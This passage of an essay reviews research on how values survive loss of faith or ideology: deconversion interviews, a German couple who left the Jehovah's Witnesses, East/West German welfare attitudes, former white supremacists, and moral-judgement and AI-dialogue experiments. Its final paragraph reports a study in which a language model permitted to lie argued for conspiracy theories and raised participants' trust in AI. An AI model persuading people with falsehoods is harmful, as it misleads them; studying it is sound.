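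Interviewers first asked each leaver an open question about their life before and after leaving. A second interview had 25 questions on subjects such as relationships, moral commitments and death. Of the 99 leavers whose route the team could identify, 29 had made secular exits, 24 privatising, 16 integrating, 9 heretical and 8 oppositional, and 13 had switched to a similar organisation. The team had chosen people for variety, so these counts don't measure how common each route is.

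The team built four biographical types from the interviews. People in the "pursuit of autonomy" type grew up in a religion, came to find it confining, and gradually left in adolescence or early adulthood. Most became secular or looked for beliefs of their own. People in the "barred from paradise" type had joined a demanding group as adolescents or adults, often hoping it would heal an early trauma. They left in bitter disappointment, sometimes decades later, and almost never joined another religious organisation.

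Those "finding a new frame of reference" wanted more guidance and intensity than their mainline church offered, and mostly went to a stricter group. The last type, "life-long quests – late revisions", covers seekers who leave one group after another because their needs aren't met, usually for a more liberal group.

A forecaster might guess Ruth's type from what is already true of her. If she grew up in her church and has begun to find it narrow, she resembles the people in pursuit of autonomy. If she joined at thirty after a bereavement and trusts her bishop as she would a father, a scandal could put her among the people barred from paradise. She would then probably reject the whole creed, as most people of that type did.

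This is only a guess, because the team sorted people after they had left and relied on the leavers' own accounts of why. Researchers could test the types by sorting current believers first and then waiting to see which routes they took.

The team also rated how people reasoned about faith, using a scale based on the theologian James Fowler's work. At stage 3, people mostly adopt their group's views. At stage 4, they examine those views and work out their own. Between 70% and 80% of current members were at stage 3, while half of the leavers were at stage 4.

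This may be a change in how a faith is structured, which scores on values can miss. But people who already reason at stage 4 may simply be more likely to leave.

### What the later interviews added

More than ten years after the first interviews, the team interviewed 45 participants again. The project's page puts the number at 53 and lists 39 who took part a third time. The John Templeton Foundation reports that the researchers have recently completed a fourth round. Only about one in six of the original interviewees appear in the follow-up book, and people willing to discuss their faith for a third or fourth time may be more interested in religion than other leavers.

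These interviews made the routes people take after leaving look less final. *I freed myself from this narrow faith* (Steppacher, Bullik and colleagues, 2022) presents Franziska and Sylvia-Marie, who left God as young adults and later in life found what the chapter calls "the Divine". At twenty-five, either might have seemed to have lost her faith for good.

In *But slowly I get the feeling that I do not fit*, Keller, Bullik and Silver (2022) ask whether repeated deconversion is associated with mental health problems, using the cases of Mia and Paris, who each deconverted more than once in young adulthood. If it is, the direction of causation would matter to anyone extrapolating such a person's wishes. Distress might drive someone out of one community after another, and a calmer version of that person could have stayed in the first. But losing several communities might also cause the distress,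 so an idealised version of the person could have good reasons for every departure and still be worse off for leaving.

Streib told the foundation that he can't describe a fixed sequence of steps people go through as they age, because there is too much variety and a crisis may lead them to cope in a new way. In *Faith in Development*, Streib and Hood (2024) similarly reject the idea that a person is either religious or not and, once that is settled, stays that way for life. This makes it hard to predict a single endpoint for Ruth, though a person can change labels several times while wanting much the same things throughout.

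### Gudrun and Werner

Gudrun and Werner are pseudonyms for a German couple who left two religious groups together. The Bielefeld team interviewed them separately in 2003, 2013 and 2018. *A Faithful Journey* (Bullik, 2022) compares their accounts, and *Leitmotifs in Life Stories* (Bullik, 2024) tells their story at greater length.

Werner's mother joined the Jehovah's Witnesses in East Germany around 1950, during a personal crisis. The state banned the group that year. When officials tried to put Werner in a youth home because of her religion, she fled with him to the West. He hated preaching from door to door. While learning a trade, he made a friend outside the group, and they began riding their motorbikes instead of attending meetings.

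He was close to leaving when he met Gudrun, a convinced Witness whose mother had also joined. Other members warned her against him, but the two became part of a circle of young Witnesses who ate and studied together on Sundays, and he soon agreed to be baptized. In 2003 he called this the start of his "personal disaster".

The Witnesses predicted that the world would end in 1975. It didn't, and the couple argued about their religion until they left in 1977. Gudrun defended the doctrine and tried to keep her husband in the group. Werner ordered critical books and spent whole nights working through the teachings one by one to disprove them to his wife and his mother. He worried that leaving would create a mental vacuum he would have to fill. Gudrun told the interviewer that she sensed it was over when she held the first of the books, and that the scales fell from her eyes when she read it.

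They then attended the regional Protestant church, but Gudrun felt that something was missing. After moving to another town, they found a Charismatic parish with lively services and prayers for healing. She called it a revival of their faith. Werner was also enthusiastic at first.

Werner turned against the parish after a man with cancer died. A leader and several members had told the man and his wife that God had shown them he would be healed. Werner could not accept that people had given a dying man false hope. He did not object to the prayers or the laying on of hands. He had prayed hard himself, and felt guilty about it afterwards.

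The couple were leaving the parish when the team first interviewed them in 2003, and Werner was further along than Gudrun. In 2013 Gudrun said that Werner had worked hard to free her from it, and that she had cried a lot and feared she would lose her faith and have nothing left. By 2018 she was 83 and he was 79, and they belonged to no congregation. Every morning they prayed together and spent about 15 minutes discussing a Bible text.

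### What each of them kept

In 1977 both stopped believing that the Witnesses had the truth, but they still believed in God. Although much of their life had rested on the belief they lost, this was a smaller loss than the one Ruth faces. They are also poor examples of any one route, because they moved first to a church more at ease with society, then to one somewhat less so, and then into private faith.

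They had lived through the same events in the same order, but they kept different things. In all three interviews Gudrun described a loving God who supported her, and she still needed the company of other believers. In 2018 she was still going to a women's group and prayer circles that her husband disliked. She had few criticisms of either group's teachings and mostly missed the people.

Werner went on testing religious claims against his own standards. He had taken a personal relationship with God from the Charismatic parish, and he used biblical scholarship to examine almost everything else. By the last interview he no longer took the Bible literally or thought of God as almighty. He looked back on both groups with little regret, though he admitted that he felt lonely and envied Gudrun her circles.

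Bullik thinks Gudrun would probably not have left any of her communities on her own initiative. If so, where she ended up depended heavily on whom she married. Ruth's future might similarly depend on whether she first confides in her sister or her colleague.

However, Gudrun's two departures look rather different to someone extrapolating her wishes. She left the Witnesses after a prophecy had failed and a book had convinced her. If she had known more, she would probably have left them under almost any circumstances. She left the Charismatic parish because Werner wanted the couple to leave. In 2003 she said that she could excuse some of what went on there, since she saw the human beings behind it and thought they meant no harm. It is hard to think of a further fact that would have settled whether to forgive them or leave. With a more tolerant husband, she might well have stayed even if fully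 informed.

One of her moral views changed while her belief in God did not. In 2003 she thought modern sexual freedoms had turned out badly for humankind. In 2013 she said she used to reject homosexuality totally and now saw it differently. In 2018 she still spoke of people developing "in the wrong direction", but said so many things influence a person that she couldn't judge. Her questionnaire results fit this to some extent. Her score for openness to unfamiliar religions and worldviews rose from 3.2 in 2013 to 4.2 in 2018, while the sample average rose from 3.57 to 3.75.

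If Gudrun had become an atheist in 2005, she might have changed because German society was changing around her, because she had left a conservative parish, or because she had thought about it for longer. A researcher would naturally have attributed the change to her loss of faith.

### Changes people report and changes researchers observe

Most evidence about why people leave a religion comes from what they say years later. Interviews with former members of extremist movements have the same weakness. People leave things out, exaggerate and play things down so that their lives make sense as a story. Researchers who interview the same person several times can compare the answers to separate the change the person reports from the change the researchers observe.

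In 2013, Gudrun said that in the last few years she had discovered God as a father and could now call him "Abba", an Aramaic word for father. But she had already told the interviewer in 2003 that God was her father and that she could call him "Abba". She may have felt this much more strongly by 2013, but a researcher who had only the second interview would have recorded a recent transformation in her faith.

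Werner's story changed without his acknowledging it. In 2003 he said he had got his wife and mother out of the Witnesses. In 2018 he said that he and his wife, Gudrun, had decided together to leave and had written a joint letter to the head of their congregation. Bullik suggests that Werner had come to think more highly of her in old age and that the new version is a tribute to her.

His account of his childhood also changed. In the first interview he remembered his mother telling him to pray when he was in kindergarten during the war, and said this early trust gave him an advantage over people born into the Witnesses. In the second he said he had grown up as an atheist with no religious affiliation.

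Which of Werner's values appear to have survived depends on the year of the interview. In the first account, he lost one form of a faith he had held since early childhood, and what remained in old age could date from before his time with the Witnesses. In the second, everything he believed at 79 began with the Witnesses or came later.

Parts of Werner's story hardly changed, but that isn't good evidence that they are accurate. He used to speak at meetings of former Witnesses about how he and Gudrun had left, and Bullik thinks his story may be consistent because he has told it so often. By 2018 he had condensed it into a series of awakenings, with intellectual doubt as the only reason for leaving.

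One of Werner's memories is relevant to whether values survive a loss of belief. The Witnesses had expelled a young woman for having a child outside marriage. When she came to their building with a pram, Werner and others let her pass on the stairs without greeting her. He was still ashamed of this in 2003. He blamed indoctrination, but added that they had felt uncomfortable even then, and that a real hardliner would have had no pangs of conscience.

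If this is right, Werner was already kind as a Witness, and his religion had only stopped him from acting on it. That would make him a fairly clear example of a terminal value that outlasts a creed. But a man who is ashamed of what he did has a motive to remember disliking it. Nobody asked Werner at the time how he felt, so he might have felt nothing on the stairs and become kind, or at least kind in this way, after he left.

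Repeated interviews don't remove the researcher's judgement either. In her article, Bullik describes the couple's last move as a privatising exit, because they kept their faith and practised it at home. In her book, she says Werner's could count as a heretical exit because of his scholarly approach to the Bible, though he had made no further move between the two publications. In a case like his, the boundary between keeping an old faith and adopting a new one is vague, and some of the people in the survey counts must have been close to that boundary too.

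The first interviews took place in 2003, 26 years after the couple left the Witnesses, so everything about 1977 is recollection. The most reliable part of the case is what happened after 2003, because the team interviewed them while they were leaving the Charismatic parish and twice more afterwards. The 2003 interviews show that Gudrun cared most about the people and Werner about whether the teaching was true, which was a fairly good guide to what each of them would miss fifteen years later. But someone reading only those interviews would not have foreseen that Gudrun would soften her views on homosexuality, or that Werner would stop believing that God is almighty.

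## The end of communism and departures from extremist movements

Gudrun and Werner chose to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses, and most of the former believers in the surveys and panels also left by choice. When the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, whole populations lost an official belief system at roughly the same time, including people who would never have chosen to give it up. Those people resemble in that respect a contented believer like Ruth, who might lose her faith only if somebody proved it false to her.

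They are a poor match in other respects. Many citizens had only pretended to believe in communism, so they had no belief to lose. People's circumstances also changed along with the official creed. East Germany adopted West Germany's laws, institutions and economic system almost overnight in 1990, and many East Germans soon lost their jobs. If Ruth stopped believing in God in the same month that her church, her school and her bank all closed, it would be hard to tell which loss had changed what she wanted.

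### Values in Eastern Europe

Schwartz and Bardi (1997), in *Influences of adaptation to communist rule on value priorities in Eastern Europe*, compared schoolteachers and university students from nine Eastern European and 12 Western European countries. They used a set of values meant for comparing cultures, which differs from the ten that describe individuals. They expected Eastern Europeans to care a lot about conservatism (keeping things as they are) and hierarchy, and less about egalitarianism, mastery (getting ahead by one's own efforts), and the freedom to follow one's own ideas and pleasures. They expected a stronger pattern in countries where communism had penetrated more deeply. The results largely matched these predictions.

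Schwartz uses "egalitarianism" to mean a voluntary commitment to other people's welfare. A state that watches its citizens and rewards obedience gives them little practice at that, so people raised on slogans about equality could still care little about egalitarianism. Schwartz and Bardi based their predictions on how people adapt to life under such a regime. If they are right, people's values came more from daily experience than from the creed, and discrediting the creed would not necessarily change those values. Ruth's pastor may praise moral courage every Sunday while she learns, over twenty years of staff meetings at the church school, to defer to the head. She could stop believing everything the pastor said and still defer to the head.

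The comparison can't show that communism caused the differences. Schwartz and Bardi discuss other possible explanations, including poverty, religion and these countries' shared history before communism. *Value Adaptation to the Imposition and Collapse of Communist Regimes*, a later chapter on the same question, says there is surprisingly little direct evidence that a country's political system affects its citizens' basic values.

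### East and West Germans

Germany offers a better comparison, because the Allies divided it for reasons unrelated to what its people wanted. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, used a large household panel that had covered East Germany since 1990. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the old, families, and people who need care. Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the two answers at the state end of the scale as support for state responsibility. They classed people as East German if they had lived in East Germany before reunification, even if they had since moved, and adjusted for income, education, occupation and family.

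The results clearly suggest that 45 years of intrusive government taught East Germans to rely on the state rather than turning them against it. In 1997 they were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide, depending on the area of support. The gap was much larger among people who had spent longer under communism. It was 3 to 11 points in the youngest group, who had been children in 1990, and 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier.

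Not all of this gap is a legacy of communist values. About a quarter of it disappeared when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for the public money flowing into the poorer East. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine what happens to people, a basic tenet of communist ideology. Someone who believes this has a reason to want generous unemployment pay even if they care no more than anyone else about the unemployed. To that extent, the preference rests on a factual belief that persisted after communism ended, and an extrapolation that corrected people's beliefs might change the preference too.

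Wanting the state to help people is also different from being willing to help them yourself. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention experiments in which East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans in an anonymous three-player game, and later experiments with students found that the difference had not narrowed. The game didn't involve a government, so these results don't conflict with East Germans' support for state help. But a forecaster who recorded only that East Germans "valued solidarity" would have been right about that support and wrong about how they played the game.

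Some people object that East and West Germans may have differed all along. About 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if this were the whole explanation, the gap between an individual East German's views and West German views would have stayed the same after 1990, but individual East Germans moved towards West German views between 1997 and 2002.

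### How the forecast turned out

The gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points in those five years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that at that rate it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about two thirds of the change to individuals changing their minds and the rest to younger people replacing older ones.

Interviewers asked the same question again in 2017, and the forecast turned out to be much too optimistic. On security in illness, East Germans had been 11.3 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state in 2002, and they were still 9.8 points more likely 15 years later. At that rate the gap would take another 98 years to close. The forecast was least accurate on security for people who need care. That gap had been closing fastest and had been forecast to vanish by about 2008, but at the 2002–2017 pace it would last another 208 years. Unemployment was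 the only area where the gap kept closing quickly enough to disappear by about 2025.

Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap between East and West Germans largely stopped narrowing after 2002. It did not shrink by a statistically significant amount in any of the five areas between 2002 and 2017. On unemployment, the gap fell by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 points in this group, so most of the narrowing came from changes in who answered the survey. West Germans had also become more supportive of a role for the state in all five areas since 1997, so the two groups were not converging on the views West Germans had held when the Wall fell.

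The East Germans changed quickly at first and then kept much of the difference, which matters for claims that the effects of a religion fade with time. Even if measurements seven and twelve years after Ruth left her church showed her respect for authority falling steadily, a forecaster could not safely assume that it would keep falling until none remained. Assuming a constant half-life would also have misled a forecaster about the East Germans, because it implies that the difference eventually disappears.

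The stall in convergence also weakens the reply about migration. If East Germans had moved steadily towards Western views, it would be hard to believe that they had always been different. Because the gap between East and West Germans has stopped shrinking, migration and older regional differences could account for some of what remains. They explain less well why the gap is largest among people who lived longest under communism.

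### Whether belief in communism mattered

Many citizens never believed in communism, and the German data also allow a rough check on this problem. In 2018, interviewers asked East Germans in the panel about their lives before 1990. Researchers classed those who had belonged to the ruling party or worked in a sensitive public job as supporters of the regime. Among the rest, they classed those who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 as opponents and everyone else as a silent majority. Supporters made up about 20% of the whole group and opponents 22%.

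If the preference for state provision came from believing in communism, opponents should have resembled West Germans. In 1997 they favoured state provision more than West Germans did in all five areas, though the difference on care was not significant. Supporters tended to be further from West Germans, but they differed significantly from opponents in only two areas. By 2017 supporters no longer consistently favoured the state more than opponents did. The estimates were higher for supporters in two areas and lower in three, with wide margins of error.

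Party membership is a weak sign of belief, since people joined for their careers, and people may misremember or reinterpret what they did thirty years earlier. But someone who marched against the regime and still wants the state to pay for old age probably didn't get that view from Marxist theory. They may have grown used to that support, or liked that part of the system. Their view could also partly be a reaction to the turmoil of the 1990s rather than a trace of communism, because the first measurement came seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had already seen factories close.

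The views of East Germans who had moved to the West differed from those of West Germans at most half as much as the views of those who stayed. Living among West Germans may have changed the movers' views, or people who already liked the market may have been keener to move. Similarly, former believers who keep their religious friends may be influenced by them, or people whose values remain closer to their friends' may be more likely to keep those friendships.

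### Newer evidence

DIW Berlin's *25 years of German Unity* (2015) reported that East and West Germans were converging in their attitudes to the welfare state but still differed in party loyalty and turnout. A newer experiment, described in *From Division to Democracy* (Brehm, Zhou and Denney, 2025), partly supports these findings. In it, 2,071 Germans repeatedly chose between two fictional politicians with randomly assigned positions on democracy, the economy, welfare, gender and ethnic diversity. If a position has no influence, people choose the politicians who hold it 50% of the time.

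East and West Germans both chose politicians who wanted the government to take more responsibility for people's welfare 51% to 52% of the time. But those who had grown up in East Germany were considerably older, and when Brehm and colleagues matched them with West Germans of similar age, sex and education, the East Germans again favoured redistribution more. Participants in the experiment also answered a different question from those in the panel. Someone who thinks the state should provide everything, and believes it already does, has no reason to pick a politician who wants it to do more.

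Views on diversity differed more clearly. West Germans chose politicians who said that diversity erodes a country's unity only 45% of the time, while East Germans were almost indifferent. People who had grown up under communism chose defenders of democracy 58% of the time, nearly as often as West Germans (59%), but Easterners who had not grown up under communism did so only about 55% of the time. These younger people never had a communist creed to lose, so their views must come from their parents or the region's troubles since 1990. DW's *Where does Germany stand 35 years after reunification?* (2025) likewise describes a wide gap even among young people who have only known a united country.

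Brehm and colleagues also tested 311 North Korean migrants in South Korea. The migrants chose defenders of democracy about 7 percentage points less often than native South Koreans, who chose them 61% of the time. Migrants who had lived in the South longer seemed slightly less keen on democracy than recent arrivals, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. If the difference is real, an old system's influence can grow as people become disappointed with the new one. However, the migrants chose to leave North Korea, so this comparison lacks the main advantage of the German one.

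### Former white supremacists

People who leave an extremist movement also choose to go, and many come to find their old values repellent. In 2017 the criminologist Pete Simi and colleagues published an analysis of long life-history interviews with 89 former white supremacists in the United States. The interviewees wanted to change, but many described unwanted hateful thoughts, feelings and bodily reactions, often triggered by something in their surroundings. Some also slipped back into old behaviour. They compared the experience to an addiction, and Simi and colleagues call these lingering effects an identity residual.

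The interviews can't show how common this is, since nobody has a list of former white supremacists from which to draw a fair sample. They also lack a comparison group. Many people who never joined such a movement have prejudiced reactions that they dislike, and former members might just watch themselves more closely. But the accounts describe reactions that a questionnaire on values could easily miss. A man who rejects racism might score the same as someone who was never racist, and still feel his fists clench when he hears a foreign language in a shop.

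Comparing the experience to an addiction could also be a convenient excuse. Someone who says "that's not who I really am" after an outburst may be struggling to change, or may only want others to overlook it. Philosophers who write about backsliding tell the two apart partly by what the person does next. Someone trying to change takes responsibility for the outburst and is disappointed by it, while someone in denial treats it as something that merely happened to them.

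The same philosophical work helps explain why the old reactions persist. Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which people value themselves, such as parent or teacher. On a different account, an identity also shapes how the world looks to a person before they reflect on it. A woman who decides to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong immediately changes how she thinks of herself. But a tense conversation may still look to her like an occasion for an apology, and she may apologise before she has thought about it. Her apology is more than a reflex, because it makes sense in light of an identity she used to have, but it conflicts with what she now thinks she should do.

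### Endorsed and disowned residue

Suppose Ruth has been an unbeliever for five years. She still visits lonely neighbours, as her church taught her to, and would be sorry to stop. She also still feels afraid when she works on a Sunday, and would gladly be rid of the fear. Surveys of religious residue mostly don't separate the traces people want to keep from the ones they want to lose. Some former believers in God still half believe in hell, and presumably many of them wish they didn't.

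Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolated volition includes being closer to the person one wishes to be, so it seems to favour counting only what a person endorses. A helper would then respect Ruth's visits and ignore her fear when working out what she wants. This gives the right result for the former white supremacists, because a man who has spent years trying not to hate people would be appalled if an assistant treated his clenched fists as a sign of what he wants.

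But the rule can have opposite results depending on when someone applies it. While Ruth was devout, she disowned her doubts and might have called them temptations. A helper who removed everything she disowned then would have removed the doubts and left her a firmer believer. Five years after she lost her faith, the same rule would remove what is left of her belief. Each version of Ruth would approve of the result, so we can't use her approval to decide which version to start from.

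The white supremacists are an easier case because their endorsement isn't the only reason to favor their new values. Their movement taught them falsehoods about other people, and it is hard to think of a fact about a stranger in a shop that would make an informed person hate them for their race. A former member who became a racist again and disowned his years of tolerance would not deserve the same deference, at least if the extrapolation is supposed to include more knowledge. There are fewer such reasons in Ruth's case. Her fear of Sunday work depends on a belief that may be false, but her habit of deferring to older people might not depend on any belief. If she disowns the habit because her new friends laugh at it, she might endorse it again if she had other friends.

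Reactions that a person has disowned still matter to a helper as part of that person's situation, much as a bad knee would. A former white supremacist may want help dealing with his old feelings, including avoiding the music and people that bring them back. An assistant that planned his week as if he had never had those feelings would serve him badly.

Some people also hold values left over from an old belief system without having noticed it. Most East Germans who want the state to pay for old age probably just think it is the right policy. They might endorse it as firmly if someone told them where their view came from. They would have some reason to, since the older ones have lived under both systems and most West Germans have lived under only one. Ruth's habit of deference is different if she has never considered the alternative, because nobody can say yet whether she endorses it.

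What people teach their children can show what they endorse. Doepke and Klasing (2026), in *Preparing Kids for Capitalism*, used the German household panel to compare parents' attitudes with those of their adult children. Among East German families, the link between parents' and children's willingness to take risks was more than a third weaker for children who grew up around reunification than for those who grew up earlier. Doepke and Klasing think parents, even cautious ones, deliberately prepared their children for a market economy, which rewards risk-taking more. The link weakened most in families where parents were most involved, which supports this explanation over the idea that children simply copied the world around them.

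After reunification, children resembled their parents more closely in trust and patience, apparently because the state no longer competed with parents in bringing up children. So a cautious mother in Leipzig might have hoped that her son would be patient like her but bolder. She may have seen caution as a way to get by under the old system, and patience as worth having in any system. She might also have thought that caution still suited her at fifty but would hold back a boy of ten. The evidence for such motives is indirect, because it comes from how closely parents and children resemble each other, not from what parents say they value.

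### Exchanging one rigid ideology for another

A popular view is that people who leave strict groups stay rigid and change only what they are rigid about. According to the episode summary for *What Happens When You're Done with Religion Altogether?*, an interview with Van Tongeren on the podcast A Pastor and a Philosopher Walk into a Bar, former fundamentalists often jump to new ideological extremes, though it gives no figures. In the interview, Van Tongeren suggests that a rigid faith is more likely to shatter than a flexible one, but he calls this "still an empirical question" and says his team is collecting data on it.

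A proper test would measure how dogmatic people are while they still belong to a strict group, follow those who leave, and compare them with equally dogmatic people who never joined one. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest evidence, from the Bielefeld interviews, doesn't fit the popular view very well. Few of the leavers interviewed had moved to a stricter group, and people who left demanding groups in bitter disappointment almost never joined another religious organisation.

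The interviews classified religious destinations, though, so someone who left a sect for an extreme political cause would have counted as a secular exit. But leavers were more likely than members to examine their group's views for themselves, which we would not expect if most had just exchanged one authority for another.

AlphaGalileo's *Criticism of German Reunification Has Shifted Politically* describes an analysis by Noah Schulz and Conrad Ziller of nine survey waves between 1991 and 2023. In 1991 the East Germans most sceptical of reunification were on the political left, and now criticism is especially strong on the right. Some disappointed communists may have become nationalists, but the figures would look the same if the old critics on the left had died or accepted reunification while different people on the right became discontented.

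Even if people who leave strict groups are more likely to adopt another rigid ideology, that might not help much in predicting what any one of them will do. Suppose 6% of adults hold a rigid ideology, compared with 18% of people who have left a strict group. Former members would then be three times as likely to hold one, which would explain why so many people can think of an example. But a forecaster who predicted that a given former member would not hold one would still be right 82% of the time.

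### Compared with leaving a religion

Unlike the religious panels, the German panel has the same people's answers to the same question about a preference over twenty years. It has no measurement from before 1990, so it can't show how much East Germans changed when communism ended. But it is better evidence of how long a difference lasts afterwards than a comparison between people who left religion early and people who left late. It seems to weaken the claim that former believers end up much like people who were never religious, at least within one lifetime.

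Backlash is less consistent. In some surveys, former believers are more liberal than people who never had a religion, as if they were reacting against their churches. East Germans showed no such reaction against the state, perhaps because preferring state pensions has little to do with having suffered under a dictatorship. Another reason may be that people who choose to leave an institution tend to be angry with it, and most East Germans made no such choice. If anger causes the backlash, a contented Ruth who lost her faith through an argument might keep more sympathy for her church's values than most people who leave.

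Surroundings seem to matter in all three cases, but in different ways. Religious friends may help former believers keep values they are often happy to have, and East Germans who stayed in the East kept more of their preference for state provision. For former white supremacists, seeing old companions can bring back reactions they have spent years trying to lose. A helper who wanted Ruth to keep only the traces of her faith that she endorses could not simply advise her to stay close to her church friends or to avoid them, because Sunday lunch with them might remind her to visit her neighbours but also revive her fear of hell.

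## Experiments on whether the order and setting of reflection change its outcome

No experiment takes away a person's core belief system, so the experiments relevant to Ruth's case are indirect and study smaller things, such as judgements about imaginary accidents or belief in single conspiracy theories. Their advantage is that researchers assign each participant's path at random. People who leave a religion by different routes usually differed before they left, so nobody can be sure that the route explains where they ended up. When researchers randomly split hundreds of people between two paths, the groups should start out alike on average, so a clear difference between them at the end comes from the path.

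### Moral dilemmas in a different order

Philosophers often discuss two cases about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and condemn the push. But people who read Push first are much less likely to accept diverting the boxcar in Switch.

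Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups, and it also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. Philosophers who had read Switch first were more likely to endorse the doctrine, although by then all of them had read the same cases. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports a larger gap when the orders of two pairs of cases pushed philosophers in the same direction. With one arrangement 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, and with the other 28% did.

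This is a fairly pure example of path dependence, and it concerns the kind of principle an idealised Ruth might use to settle later questions. She might adopt a stricter principle about vows if she thought about a cruel divorce before a kind one than if she thought about them in the other order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. The effect on judgements of the cases was substantial again, but the effect on the doctrine disappeared:

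| Measure | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness of Switch, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine in 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed the doctrine in 2015 | 59% | 62% |

Given the margin of error, the effect in 2015 could have been at most 6 points in the original direction, well below the original 16. But the two questionnaires differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers in the later one answered under conditions close to the first. So the order of cases clearly affects judgements of those cases, but it may not affect people's principles, which matter more for extrapolation.

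Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether reflection reduces the order effect. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically a minute and a half on the first case. They were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% against 54%), so the instructions changed their answers, but the order effect was just as large. Philosophers who said they were experts on these cases, or had held stable opinions about them for some time, were no less affected, though the results for these smaller groups were less precise.

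A minute and a half is much shorter than the year of thinking that Yudkowsky imagines. Someone who returned to the cases over several months might notice the influence of the order and correct for it. Still, the result counts against assuming that extra thought always brings people closer to a single answer.

According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order affects only judgements of actions that people normally accept, and only when these come straight after an action they reject. The 2015 results roughly fit this, since the rating of Switch moved by a full point and that of Push by only 0.3. We might therefore expect the order of Ruth's thoughts to affect her view of divorce or Sunday work much more than her view of cruelty.

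Some related findings have replicated poorly. In one study, people who first answered puzzles that have tempting wrong answers seemed to give more utilitarian responses to moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result, and both failed. Large experiments have also mostly failed to reproduce a well-known effect of order on judgements about what someone knows.

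Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether five changes in how moral cases are described affect people's judgments. Overall, the changes influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, but only one, describing a gamble in terms of lives saved or in terms of deaths, clearly affected the philosophers by itself. Another supposed bias, between judging as the actor and judging as an observer, was probably not real in either group. A list of every published effect of this kind would therefore exaggerate how easily irrelevant details sway people.

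### Changing a belief with evidence

Ruth's main problem is a change of belief, which these dilemmas don't involve. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against the theory with tailored counterevidence, while a control group chatted with the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, and some of the participants' intentions changed.

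In 2026 the journal Science published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The basic effect still seems sound. Costello and colleagues report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size, and they released the corrected data in September 2026. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

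Later experiments varied the manner of the conversation, which makes them a test of whether people reach the same place by different paths. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model. Most of the variations in the first of two experiments made little difference:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
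|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the model will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model informs rather than persuades | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

In the second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points and a full conversation by 14.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Other experiments had similar results. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which belief fell whether or not participants knew they were talking to an AI. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried to correct claims of election fraud among 1,802 Republicans and found no significant difference between conversations tailored to people's information and those tailored to their values.

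This is some of the best evidence that extrapolation could give one answer, at least about factual beliefs. If the facts cause most of the change in belief, it matters less whether Ruth hears them from her sister, a colleague or a machine. But the first *Just the Facts* experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the size of the standard effect, so some of these variations may matter a fair amount.

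Individual outcomes also varied, despite the similar averages. In the standard version, the standard deviation of belief rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 afterwards. Part of that increase is an artefact, because the researchers had admitted only people who started at 50 or above. Still, about one in six of those who started above 50 finished below it, and most of the rest still thought their theory was more likely true than false. It would therefore have been hard to predict whether a particular person would stop believing, even knowing exactly which evidence they would see.

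Ruth's religion matters more to her than most people's conspiracy theories do to them. Among participants who called their theory very important to their understanding of the world, belief fell by 8.0 points across the versions that used evidence. In the second experiment, the effect was also smaller for such participants (9.8 points against 14.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. But in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), the conversations worked slightly better on people who believed more strongly in a conspiracy behind the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Strength of belief made no clear difference for theories about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

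The results are less reassuring when the speaker is free to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model, which was allowed to lie, to argue for or against it. Beliefs moved substantially in both directions, and arguments against the theory were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for it. Participants rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI when it had argued for the theory.

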